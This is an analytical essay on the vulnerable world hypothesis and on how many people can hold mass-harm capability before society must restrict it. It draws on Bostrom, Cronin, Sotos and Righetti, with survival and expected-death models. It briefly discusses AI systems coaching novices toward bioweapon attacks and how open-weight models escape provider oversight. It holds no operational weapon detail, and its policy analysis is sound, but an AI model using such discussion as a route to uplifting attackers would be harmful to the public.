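# When Individuals Can Cause Mass Harm: How Much Access to Destructive Capability Society Can Tolerate, and How to Limit It

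## When one person can do serious damage

Some technologies let one person or a small group do damage that once took an army. The main cases are biology, nuclear materials and cyberattack. Artificial intelligence is relevant because it may change how many people can do such damage. Researchers in security studies, philosophy and technology policy mainly ask how many people can have such a capability before society has to restrict it, and which measures reduce that number.

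A destructive capability is everything an actor needs to cause large-scale harm: knowledge, skill, materials, equipment and a way to deliver it. A person who lacks any one of these cannot do the harm. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Physics students learn how fission works, but a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group believed ever to have had one. The capable population, meaning the number of people or groups who have a destructive capability or could readily acquire it, is therefore usually far smaller than the number who understand how the weapon works.

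States already hold enormous destructive power, but there are few of them, and the danger they pose comes mostly from incentives, such as the fear that a rival will strike first. Bostrom remarks that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, a handful of such actors would be no great cause for alarm. If a hundred million people had the same power, that rate would mean a hundred attackers.

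Most of the relevant technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. A capability restriction limits who can obtain a capability, rather than punishing its use or limiting the harm afterwards, so it also restricts legitimate users. How much it restricts them depends partly on who developed the technology and for whom. In *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020) distinguishes closed periods of innovation from open ones. In a closed period, states run costly, secret programmes and decide who gets access, as they did with nuclear weapons and radar. In an open period, companies and hobbyists develop cheap tools that anybody can buy and alter. Cronin prefers the word "multiuse" for these tools because so many kinds of user find purposes for them that the inventor never had in mind.

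Cronin's book *Power to the People* lists the traits that make a technology attractive to terrorists and insurgents. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) summarizes these technologies as cheap, accessible, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, effective, and adaptable to unexpected ends. In *ISSF Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that nearly all of these traits also make a technology good for innovation and ordinary use. She also thought that Cronin trusted states too readily to manage violence well, given that new technology strengthens malevolent governments too. The first objection matters for restriction because a rule that targets cheapness and ease of use will also hit useful products, and the second because somebody has to hold the power to enforce the rule.

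### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 for industrial use, and armies found it too shattering and unstable for artillery. Imitators soon produced as many as 125 varieties, and governments hesitated to regulate a product that railways and mines relied on. In Oregon a pound of it cost thirty-six cents. The Russian group Narodnaya Volya used dynamite to kill Tsar Alexander II in 1881, and according to Cronin, the explosive set off the first global wave of modern terrorism, which killed or injured thousands of civilians. A single bomb on Wall Street in 1920, which a review in Small Wars Journal attributes to one man, Mario Buda, killed 30 people by one count and 40 by another. Hammes reports that the vast majority of the 1,291 bombings in Cronin's data took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that access to the material determined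 who could attack, although factories may also have stood near the mines and industrial towns where unrest was worst. According to Hammes, regulation reduced bombings in Europe, while in the United States, which did not regulate, they continued until the country dealt with the grievances behind them.

The Kalashnikov rifle, by contrast, went from closed to open. The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 in 1948 and guarded it so closely that Moscow did not export it even to its North Korean ally during the Korean War. In 1956 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a Hungarian insurgent carrying one. Nikita Khrushchev then used the rifle to win allies and as a kind of currency, and within a few years factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. Law and colleagues cite Cronin, who uses data from the Correlates of War Project, a research programme on armed conflict,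 to report that rebels won 34.9 per cent of the time between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin cautions that the Kalashnikov is not the only reason for the rise. The later period also brought decolonization and superpower sponsorship of rebel movements. A rifle does not let one person do what an army does, and the Kalashnikov changed wars because so many people had one.

Avant asked why the book focuses on these two inventions. Cronin replied that she had set out to explain two standout cases, and had also looked at explosives such as guncotton and gelignite, which did not catch on in the same way. Her history is therefore good evidence of how weapons spread when they do, but it can't be used to estimate how often cheap new tools become weapons, because she did not choose her main cases at random.

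Nobel collected no information on the groups that used dynamite, whereas drones from the Chinese company DJI sent location data back to the manufacturer at every launch, as Jennifer Spindel points out in the roundtable by Law and colleagues. A hosted AI model is somewhat like the drone, because it runs on its provider's computers and the provider can filter, log and refuse what users ask of it. An open-weight model is more like dynamite after the sale. Anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the very large set of numerical parameters that determine how the model behaves. The developer may never learn what people do with the model and cannot recall the copies.

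### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom's thought experiment starts from a real event. On the morning of 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The bomb that followed from this idea turned out to be hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that someone could have made it by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in a particular way.

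Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but he has no good way to do it. Few colleagues will stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining would reveal the discovery. Suppose he and Einstein persuade President Roosevelt, who manages to ban nuclear physics outside high-security government facilities. Universities then close their physics departments, and the people they dismiss wonder what the secret danger could be. Some work it out, and some of those tell a friend to show that they know. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret on principle. Even if nobody in the United States ever reveals it, scientists abroad will make the same discovery.

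Controlling the materials works no better. No civilization can do without metal. A government could ban glass and seize batteries, but glass fragments would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. Even in the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who only want to see what happens would destroy many cities, and the authorities would use informers, constant digital monitoring and execution on the spot to enforce the bans. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another. The knowledge survives, so people could build the weapons again once they learn to make sheet glass and electric current.

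The story is vivid enough to hide its logic, which runs as follows:

1. Some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that a very large number of people could do mass harm with it.
2. Human motives vary so widely that, for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it.
3. The authorities cannot reliably find and stop those people beforehand.
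4. Therefore some of the people who are able will act, and their separate attacks will together amount to a catastrophe.

Bostrom says the conclusion "almost follows from the law of large numbers", the theorem that over many trials the share of a given outcome settles close to its probability. Suppose *N* people are able to carry out an attack and each has the same independent chance *p* of doing so. The expected number of attackers is *Np*, and the chance that nobody attacks is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Even if *p* is tiny, an attack is likely when *N* is large enough. For illustration, with ten million able people and a chance of one in a million each, the expected number of attackers is ten, and the chance of no attack is about 1 in 22,000.

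The word "almost" matters, though, because the relevant *p* is the fraction among people who are able, and they may not resemble everyone else. If a weapon takes ten years of laboratory training, the training selects for patient people with careers to lose. Bostrom allows for this. He calls the small fraction of people who would destroy civilization even at great personal sacrifice the apocalyptic residual, and he focuses on how far that group overlaps with the people whom the technology empowers. Easier technology weakens the selection, and in the easy-nukes world hardly any remains.

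The assumption of independence is also doubtful, and it probably makes the risk look smaller than it is. Once one city has been destroyed, everyone knows that it can be done, and Bostrom expects that knowledge to make further attacks more plausible. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion or mental illness, and curiosity as motives, and a famous precedent could strengthen most of them. These considerations don't determine the size of the residual, which has to be estimated from evidence.

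### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Easy nukes is one illustration of a broader claim. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point reach a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

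- *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States lack the surveillance and the means of interception that would make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
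- *Diverse motivations.* There are many actors, with the familiar human range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

This describes the present world. The features about policing and motives are two premises of the easy-nukes argument, so the remaining open premise is whether the technology exists. The feature about governance matters when one country's controls are useless because the weapon can come from another country.

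Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it kills at least 15 per cent of the people alive, cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade, or does comparable or greater harm. With a little over eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is more than 1.2 billion deaths. He defines a separate version of the hypothesis for extinction, but chose this lower threshold because he wants to know when the harm becomes bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to the drastic remedies he considers, including a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a monitoring device.

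Only part of the hypothesis concerns individuals. Bostrom calls an easy-nukes case a Type-1 vulnerability. His other types cover weapons that reward powerful states for striking first, slightly harmful acts that a great many ordinary people have reason to commit (he imagines a much worse form of global warming), and experiments that accidentally destroy the world. Any of these could make the hypothesis true even if no individual ever gains the power to wreck a city, so evidence about lone attackers bears only on the Type-1 part.

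The vulnerability may also be temporary. It begins when somebody discovers the technology and ends when an affordable defence arrives or society loses the means to use the weapon. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable, but changes in policing or governance could still prevent a catastrophe. Bostrom therefore denies that the hypothesis implies doom.

### How easy is too easy

A technology can be more complex than glass and a battery and still be a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom tests the boundary with three imaginary cases.

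| Case | What an attack takes | What one attack does | Bostrom's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very easy nukes | One person of no particular ability, an afternoon, a kitchen sink | A portable thermonuclear bomb goes off | Definitely a vulnerability |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | One bulky device of a few kilotons goes off | Might not quite be one |
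| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people working for a year | A single release of a biological agent kills billions | A vulnerability |

The two moderately easy cases require the same team and the same amount of time, and differ only in how much harm one success does. In the nuclear version, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might escape, although a well-resourced terrorist organization would become a much greater threat. In the biological version, a single success by one group is enough, and he expects civilization to be destroyed within a few years. As evidence that such groups exist, he cites the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and, he thinks, would probably have used them. Two organizations are weak evidence of how common such groups are, but the biological version does not require them to be common.

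Some rough arithmetic shows how steep the trade-off is. Assume that a few-kiloton bomb in a city kills 50,000 people. It would take about 25,000 such bombs to kill 15 per cent of humanity, each of them the work of five people for a year. Assume instead that a thermonuclear bomb kills three million. Then about 400 are enough, which fits Bostrom's own remark that the easy-nukes world is vulnerable because hundreds of individuals would each destroy at least one city. For the biological agent the number is one. (The economic half of his definition would probably be met much earlier in the nuclear cases, since trade and city life would break down long before the 400th explosion.)

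If a single incident would be more destructive, society can be vulnerable even when causing one is harder. Bostrom says a Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm, where "moderate" can mean the loss of a city. The number of capable people society can tolerate therefore varies by technology, depending on how often each of them would act and how much harm would follow.

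### Does such a technology exist?

All of this depends on there being a black ball to draw. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the opposing view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen deliberately does not make this the strict negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and he sees a continuum of positions between the two. He reports that he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and he suspects that many people who work on advanced technology hold the belief without having argued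 for it. He thinks the dispute depends on whether "recipes for ruin" are possible, meaning simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable procedures for catastrophic damage.

The fact that nothing terrible has turned up by accident is weak evidence of what a well-informed designer could find. One argument for the friendly view is that if catastrophe were easy to cause, it would already have happened. People have made this argument about ice-nine, the fictional form of water that freezes all other water it touches. If it could form easily, they say, it would have formed by chance at some point in Earth's history, and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen answers that chance is a very poor way to search. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random jostling have tried only an infinitesimal share of them. A person who understands water would go straight to the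 promising arrangements. Dangerous new weapons usually come from this kind of search, guided by improved understanding.

He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea of a world-consuming blaze absurd until they had learned a good deal of chemistry, after which starting one would be trivial. Nielsen admits he has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example still shows that a world can seem safe to its inhabitants because they don't understand it. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, made a similar mistake when he declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

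Nielsen's reply removes a bad reason for confidence, but it is not evidence that a recipe for ruin exists, and he does not claim it is. In nuclear physics, governments have funded a directed search for about eighty years, and the public record still contains no easy route to fissile material. Energy is not the obstacle, since Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000. Any state that wanted a bomb would have valued a shortcut highly, so the absence of one is modest evidence for a friendly world, at least in this field. It is much weaker evidence about fields where understanding is still growing fast.

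Nielsen first assumed that physics and existing technology determine whether recipes for ruin exist. He now thinks that contingent facts about the world matter too. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies against it. If he is right, whether a world is "friendly" or "vulnerable" depends partly on society's defences at the time, and a discovery that would be ruinous in one decade could be manageable in another.

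The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more sceptical. He said many people in the technology world were claiming that guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He later added a 2012 claim by the writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also added remarks by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted a historical index of weapon lethality and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

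This is a fair challenge, and Cronin's history does not answer it, because her figures cover how many attacks took place and how often rebels won, not the most harm one person can do. But the absence of a trend is weaker evidence against Bostrom than it first appears, because a black ball would be a break from earlier trends. Nobody who had plotted the power of bombs up to 1938 would have predicted Hiroshima. Sandberg's finding also suggests that the need for money and large teams has limited the harm small actors can do. A technology that removed the need for a team could end that pattern without any warning in the earlier data.

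Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. He fears that reasoning from very unlikely, very extreme scenarios will distort policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. In his paper, Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance but says almost nothing about its downsides because he considers them already well known. Hanson thinks that anyone who looks for new upsides should look as hard for new downsides. He adds that it may be very difficult to weigh an extreme scenario that favours more governance against an equally extreme one that favours less. This objection is a strong one against a proposal to put the whole world under surveillance because of a thought experiment.

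It has much less force against narrower measures for known dangers. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in certain biological laboratories, for example, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling every buyer a synthesis machine. Considering these measures doesn't require believing in a black ball. A weapon that let one person kill ten thousand people would fall far below Bostrom's threshold, but the argument that some people will attack if many are able to would still apply.

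## How many capable people are too many

Bostrom's argument implies that some people will attack if enough are able to, but it leaves open how many are enough. John Sotos offered a way to calculate this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019). He was working on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. He proposed that civilizations discover biotechnology before they can spread between the stars, and that somebody then uses it to destroy them. His model has only two parameters and applies to any technology that lets one actor do overwhelming damage.

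### Sotos's model

Let *E* be the capable population, here the number of people or groups able to end civilization. Let *P* be the annual use rate, the probability that each of them does so in a given year. As in the easy-nukes argument, the chance that *E* independent actors all refrain for a year is (1 − *P*)^*E*. If *E* and *P* stay the same from year to year, civilization survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*E*·*y*).

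The median survival time is the number of years after which the chance of having survived has fallen to one half. Setting the last expression equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives *E*·*y*·ln(1 − *P*) = ln 0.5. When *P* is small, ln(1 − *P*) is about −*P*, and ln 0.5 is about −0.7, so the median is about 0.7/(*E*·*P*) years. The mean is longer, about 1/(*E*·*P*) years. Both estimates depend only on the product *E*·*P*, so a thousand people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting are about as dangerous as a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance.

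The odds of survival halve again with each further median lifetime. Sotos calculates that about one civilization in 10^24 is left after 80 of them, which is how his calculation yields an empty galaxy.

To estimate *E*, he counted authors in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. About 1.56 million names appeared on papers about genetic techniques over eight years, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. The table shows the median survival in years for his two counts and for a smaller population of 10,000, at three values of *P*.

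| Capable population | *P* = 1 in 10 million | *P* = 1 in 100 million | *P* = 1 in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 690 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 180,000 | 39 | 390 | 3,900 |
| 1.56 million | 4.4 | 44 | 440 |

Sotos concludes that human civilization's median remaining lifetime is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology. The middle column is consistent with that estimate.

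The count of authors is the weak point. Publishing five papers on genetic techniques shows that someone has laboratory skills, or at least works with people who do. It doesn't show that they could end civilization, and at present probably nobody can. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that no existing disease combines the worst known levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach. Counting author names is also an imprecise way to count skilled people, since two researchers can share a name and many skilled technicians never publish. The figure of 180,000 is far too high as an estimate of *E* today. It is better read as a guess at how many people would be capable if a civilization-ending method existed and ordinary genetic skills were enough to carry it out.

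Cooper had already reached a similar conclusion in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that any species able to build rockets will soon use the same computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. As Sotos summarizes it, Cooper's model has 10 billion people, a rate of one in ten million a year, and a mean survival of 8,000 years. With that population and rate, Sotos's formula gives a median survival of about six hours, because 10 billion people attacking at that rate would make a thousand attacks a year.

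The two results differ so much because the models measure different things. Cooper's 8,000 years is the time until fewer than 4,000 people are left alive. At a thousand attacks a year, that is eight million attacks, and nearly all of them must leave most of humanity alive. Sotos's model ends with the first attack. So the harm done by a typical attack matters at least as much as the number of attackers, and a model that treats every attack as final can't be applied to weapons that kill thousands.

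### The largest tolerable number

Sotos asks how long civilization will last with a given number of capable people. A government deciding whether to restrict something needs to know instead how many capable people there can be before the risk exceeds what it is willing to accept.

Suppose it will accept a probability *r* of catastrophe over *T* years. The chance of survival must then be at least 1 − *r*, so (1 − *P*)^(*E*·*T*) ≥ 1 − *r*. Taking logarithms and using the same approximation as before gives the limit:

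*E* = −ln(1 − *r*) / (*P*·*T*)

With an accepted risk of 1 per cent over ten years and *P* at one in ten million, the numerator is 0.01005 and the denominator is one in a million, so the limit is about 10,000 capable people. If *P* is ten times lower, the limit rises to about 100,000. If *P* stays at one in ten million but the accepted risk is 1 per cent over a century, the limit falls to about 1,000. With that same *P* and a constant 180,000 capable people, the risk over ten years would be about 16 per cent.

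The mathematics does not determine what *r* should be. Even a seemingly strict limit of one per cent per decade would give a society about a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a thousand years.

*P* in this formula is the chance that a capable person attacks and succeeds. It is easy to confuse with the chance that they try, which may be far larger. If only one attempt in a hundred works, the tolerable number of capable people for a given rate of attempts is a hundred times higher, rising from 10,000 to a million. The formula has no separate term for defence, so *P* has to include its effect. A defence that made nine out of ten attacks fail would cut the risk as much as removing nine out of ten capable people.

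### When the number grows

The assumption that *E* stays constant is hard to defend for a technology that is getting cheaper. In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) call it unfounded and suppose instead that the number of capable actors grows exponentially as equipment gets cheaper.

When the number of capable people changes over time, the risk can be calculated from actor-years, the sum of the number of capable people in each year. Ten thousand people one year and 20,000 the next make 30,000 actor-years. The chance of survival is then about e^(−*P* × actor-years). If *P* is one in ten million and the population stays at 10,000, median survival is about 690 years. If the population starts at 10,000 but doubles every 20 years, the median falls to 93 years. It falls to 56 years if the population doubles every ten years, and to 16 if it doubles every two.

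Shovelain and Turchin's paper is an unfinished draft that switches between two formulas. The one they use for their main example multiplies the final number of actors by the whole elapsed time, as though every actor had been capable from the start. In the example, there is one actor at first, *P* is one in 100,000, and the number of actors grows by 65 per cent a year. After 20 years, this formula gives a risk of almost 99 per cent, but adding up the actor-years correctly gives about a third. The error is large for any particular date, but the corrected risk reaches 99 per cent only about five years later. Their main finding therefore holds on their assumptions: the risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings of the number of actors, and starting with a *P* ten times lower delays this by only about five years.

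The assumption about growth is less secure. Shovelain and Turchin base it on computing and DNA sequencing, whose costs have fallen steeply. But a person also needs skill, materials and a way to deliver the weapon, and a lack of any of these can hold down the number of capable people even when equipment prices collapse. They also acknowledge that a smaller catastrophe could stop technological progress before larger ones become possible.

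If they are even roughly right about growth, a one-off restriction on a spreading technology mostly delays the harm, and its value depends on what society does with the extra time. In the original model, where the number of capable people is constant, halving that number doubles the median survival time. If the number instead doubles every ten years, halving it at the start raises the median from 56 years to 66, a gain of one doubling time, and even a tenfold cut raises it only to 89.

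### Harm short of the end of civilization

Most attacks that people worry about would kill thousands or millions and leave civilization intact. For these, the chance of at least one attack is a poor measure, because the second attack does as much damage as the first. Expected deaths are more useful:

expected deaths a year = capable people × yearly attempts per person × chance of success × deaths per success

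In an example with invented numbers, 50,000 people are capable of causing mass harm, and each has a one-in-five-million chance of trying in a given year. That makes an average of one attempt a century. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a success comes about once in a thousand years. If each success kills 200,000 people, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. The actual toll would be zero in almost every year, which is one reason we can learn little about a risk of this kind from a long period without deaths.

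This formula also needs less than Sotos's does. Attackers don't have to act independently for it to hold, as long as the average rates are right. Suppose there is one attack every ten years on average. If attacks are independent, the chance of a quiet decade is 37 per cent. If they come in bursts of five, because one war or one movement sets off several people at once, the bursts come every 50 years and the chance of a quiet decade is 82 per cent. Expected deaths are the same in both cases. (Imitation is another matter, since a first attack that inspires others raises the average rate itself.)

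In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, applies a longer version of the formula to individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. He splits the chance of success into the chances of managing the laboratory work, getting through the practical obstacles without being stopped, and having a release grow into an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. In his baseline, about 89,000 people (90 per cent range 23,000 to 405,000) could make a virus and get past the obstacles. The baseline estimate for the chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15 per cent a year, with an expected toll of about 2,000 deaths a year.

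He assumes that 0.3 in a million biologists with laboratory doctorates would attempt an attack in a given year, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million other people. His central values imply that the biologists are roughly a seventh of the capable people but make about 70 per cent of the attempts. When he models AI systems good enough to coach beginners, the capable population rises about elevenfold, to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, to 1.05 per cent. The risk rises less because most of the newcomers belong to groups with lower rates of attempts, even though he doubles those rates on the assumption that easier attacks tempt more people. The number of capable people can therefore be a misleading measure of risk if it ignores which groups the additional people belong to.

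Six subject-matter experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the estimates, and their typical answers were close to the original figures. This agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had already read the draft and its numbers. They were also very unsure, with ranges that spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for yearly deaths.

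Deaths per success may be the hardest term to estimate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use earlier studies of chemical and biological terrorism, which found that attacks killing ten times as many people are only about three times rarer. Each tenfold step up in scale therefore adds about three times as many expected deaths as the step below it, so the average depends mostly on attacks of a size nobody has seen. If no attack could kill more than a million people, this pattern gives an average of about 2,000 deaths per attack. If the limit is a billion, the average is 63,000, even though small attacks are just as frequent. They call the extrapolation naive, which is fair, since the data contain nothing near the top of the scale. But the record of small attacks clearly can't determine the average by itself.

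### What halving the number buys

Expected deaths are proportional to the number of capable people, so halving that number halves expected deaths whatever the starting point, provided the people removed are as likely to attack as those who remain. The risk of a single final catastrophe instead equals 1 − e^(−*E*·*P*·*T*), where *E*·*P*·*T* is the number of catastrophic attacks expected over the period if the first did not prevent the rest.

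| *E*·*P*·*T* | Risk | Risk after halving *E* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

In the top two rows, halving the number of capable people almost halves the risk. In the bottom row, it barely reduces the risk, because at least one catastrophe is almost certain whether five or ten are expected. A society would have to cut the number of capable people a thousandfold to move from the bottom row to the top. Restriction works best while the risk is still small, which is also when it is hardest to persuade people that it is needed.

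Bostrom writes that halving the apocalyptic residual would plausibly remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk from technologies like easy nukes, which seems to conflict with the top rows. He explains this estimate in words, and the arithmetic behind it is short.

Some such technologies would need only one willing attacker to devastate civilization, and others would need thousands. Bostrom doesn't know which kind will turn up, so he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. For example, if a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the true figure is about as likely to be one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. He is considering only technologies that make the world vulnerable, so the existing residual of willing attackers must be large enough to cause the devastation. The number of attackers needed therefore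 lies between one and the present size of the residual, with each order of magnitude in that range about equally likely.

Halving the residual lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. This helps only in scenarios where the number needed lies between the new residual and the old one. Those make up 10 per cent of scenarios (0.3/3) if the whole scale covers three orders of magnitude, and 5 per cent (0.3/6) if it covers six.

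Bostrom also finds it plausible that there are more than one in a million people whom no punishment would deter. In a population of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people, which is 3.9 orders of magnitude above one. In the middle of his range, halving that number would remove 0.3 of those 3.9 orders of magnitude, or just under 8 per cent of the risk.

A version of the result also holds in Sotos's model, where one attack is always enough to cause catastrophe. Suppose that *E*·*P*·*T* could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Halving *E* then lowers the average risk from about 54 per cent to 49 per cent. The cut helps only in the narrow range of cases where the outcome was in doubt, because catastrophe was already unlikely at lower values and remains almost certain at higher ones.

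So the small percentage comes from ignorance about the scale of the problem, together with the assumption that the danger is often overwhelming. Without that assumption, the percentage is higher. If the present residual were only halfway up a scale spanning three orders of magnitude, so that many of the technologies needed more attackers than exist, halving it would remove 0.3/1.5, or 20 per cent, of the risk. If one attack is enough and attacks are known to be rare, halving the residual would remove half the risk, as in the top rows of the table. Bostrom accepts something close to this. In the first years of a dangerous technology, only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use it, and he thinks closer screening of applicants could then make "a meaningful dent" in the risk.

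Large cuts also do much better under Bostrom's arithmetic. On the same 3.9-order scale, a tenfold reduction removes about a quarter of the risk and a thousandfold reduction about three quarters. Persuasion and mental health care are unlikely to shrink the residual a thousandfold, but controlling a scarce material can shrink the number of capable people by that much, as the difficulty of making fissile material has done for nuclear weapons. The argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on changing people's motives, but it counts against restriction only where restriction can make no more than modest cuts.

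### Unequal attackers and an unknown rate

Sotos's basic formula uses the same rate *P* for every capable actor. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) extends it to groups with different rates. If *N*₁ actors have rate *P*₁, *N*₂ have rate *P*₂ and so on, the chance of surviving *y* years is [(1 − *P*₁)^*N*₁ × (1 − *P*₂)^*N*₂ × …]^*y*. When all the rates are small, the median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by the sum of the products *N*·*P*, so a small group with a high rate can shorten it more than a large group with a low rate.

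For a given average *P*, differences between the people in a fixed population always make survival less likely. Suppose ten million people are capable and the average rate is one in ten million. If everyone has that rate, the chance of surviving a year is 37 per cent. In the extreme case, where one person is certain to attack and nobody else ever would, the average is the same but the chance of survival is zero. The effect is slight when even the most dangerous person has only a small chance of acting in any year. Sotos discusses no other effect of variation.

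A second kind of variation works in the opposite direction. Everyone might have the same *P*, but nobody knows what it is. With a million capable people over ten years, if *P* is known to be one in ten million, the chance of survival is again 37 per cent. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that *P* is one in a million and a 90 per cent chance that it is zero, the average is still one in ten million, but the chance of survival rises to 90 per cent, because in nine cases out of ten nobody attacks.

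People have made the same mistake about the Fermi paradox. As Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) explains, they multiply their best estimates of each factor needed for alien life and conclude that the galaxy should be full of it. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord replied that when the factors are very uncertain, the average number of civilizations can be large even with a good chance that there are none. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) finds something similar for threats to survival. If a fixed fraction of civilizations survives each threat and the number of threats is unknown, the overall chance of survival stays appreciable, because there may be only a few threats.

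Millett and Snyder-Beattie, however, argue that uncertainty about a very low risk usually makes the risk larger. Their point and the example above are both correct, because the example keeps the average *P* the same as the uncertainty grows, while someone who starts from a low best guess and then admits that it may be wrong is raising the average. If the best guess for *P* is one in a billion, a million capable people create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in ten years. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is one in a million, the risk rises to about 6 per cent, and about five of those six percentage points come from the possibility that the best guess is far too low.

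Righetti's baseline is skewed in the same way. His 2,000 deaths a year is the middle of a range that runs from 146 to 35,000. If the estimates follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for quantities calculated by multiplying uncertain factors, their average is about 8,000. That average is the right figure for weighing a restriction's drawbacks against expected deaths.

For a strict limit on risk, uncertainty about *P* hardly changes the tolerable number of capable people, as long as the average stays the same. With a limit of 1 per cent risk over ten years, the tolerable number is 10,000 if *P* is known to be one in ten million. It is about 10,500 if *P* has a 10 per cent chance of being one in a million and a 90 per cent chance of being zero. The high chance that nobody would ever attack barely raises the number, because the average comes entirely from the one-in-a-million case.

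## How many people would use such a capability

The tolerable number of capable people depends on the annual use rate, *P*. Nobody has measured *P*, so even weak evidence about it is useful. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* assumes its values of *P*, and Bostrom offers no data for putting more than one person in a million in the apocalyptic residual.

### Wishes and yearly rates

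Bostrom's figure is a share of the population, while *P* is a rate per year. Suppose 10,000 people are capable and each has a one-in-a-million chance of belonging to the residual. The chance that at least one of them does is about 1 per cent. If nobody's motives change and nobody new becomes capable, the total risk can't rise above that, however many years pass. Misreading one in a million as a yearly rate would give a risk of nearly 10 per cent after ten years and 63 per cent after a century.

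People's motives change, so it matters how many people come to want mass destruction each year and how long the wish lasts. If one person in a million has the wish at any given moment and it typically lasts six months, two people in a million develop it each year. If one in twenty of them acts before it fades, *P* is one in ten million. If the same share of people have the wish but it lasts fifty years, only one person in 50 million develops it each year, and *P* can't stay above that once the people who already had the wish have acted. A weapon that suddenly became easy to make could therefore bring a burst of attacks, followed by a much lower rate.

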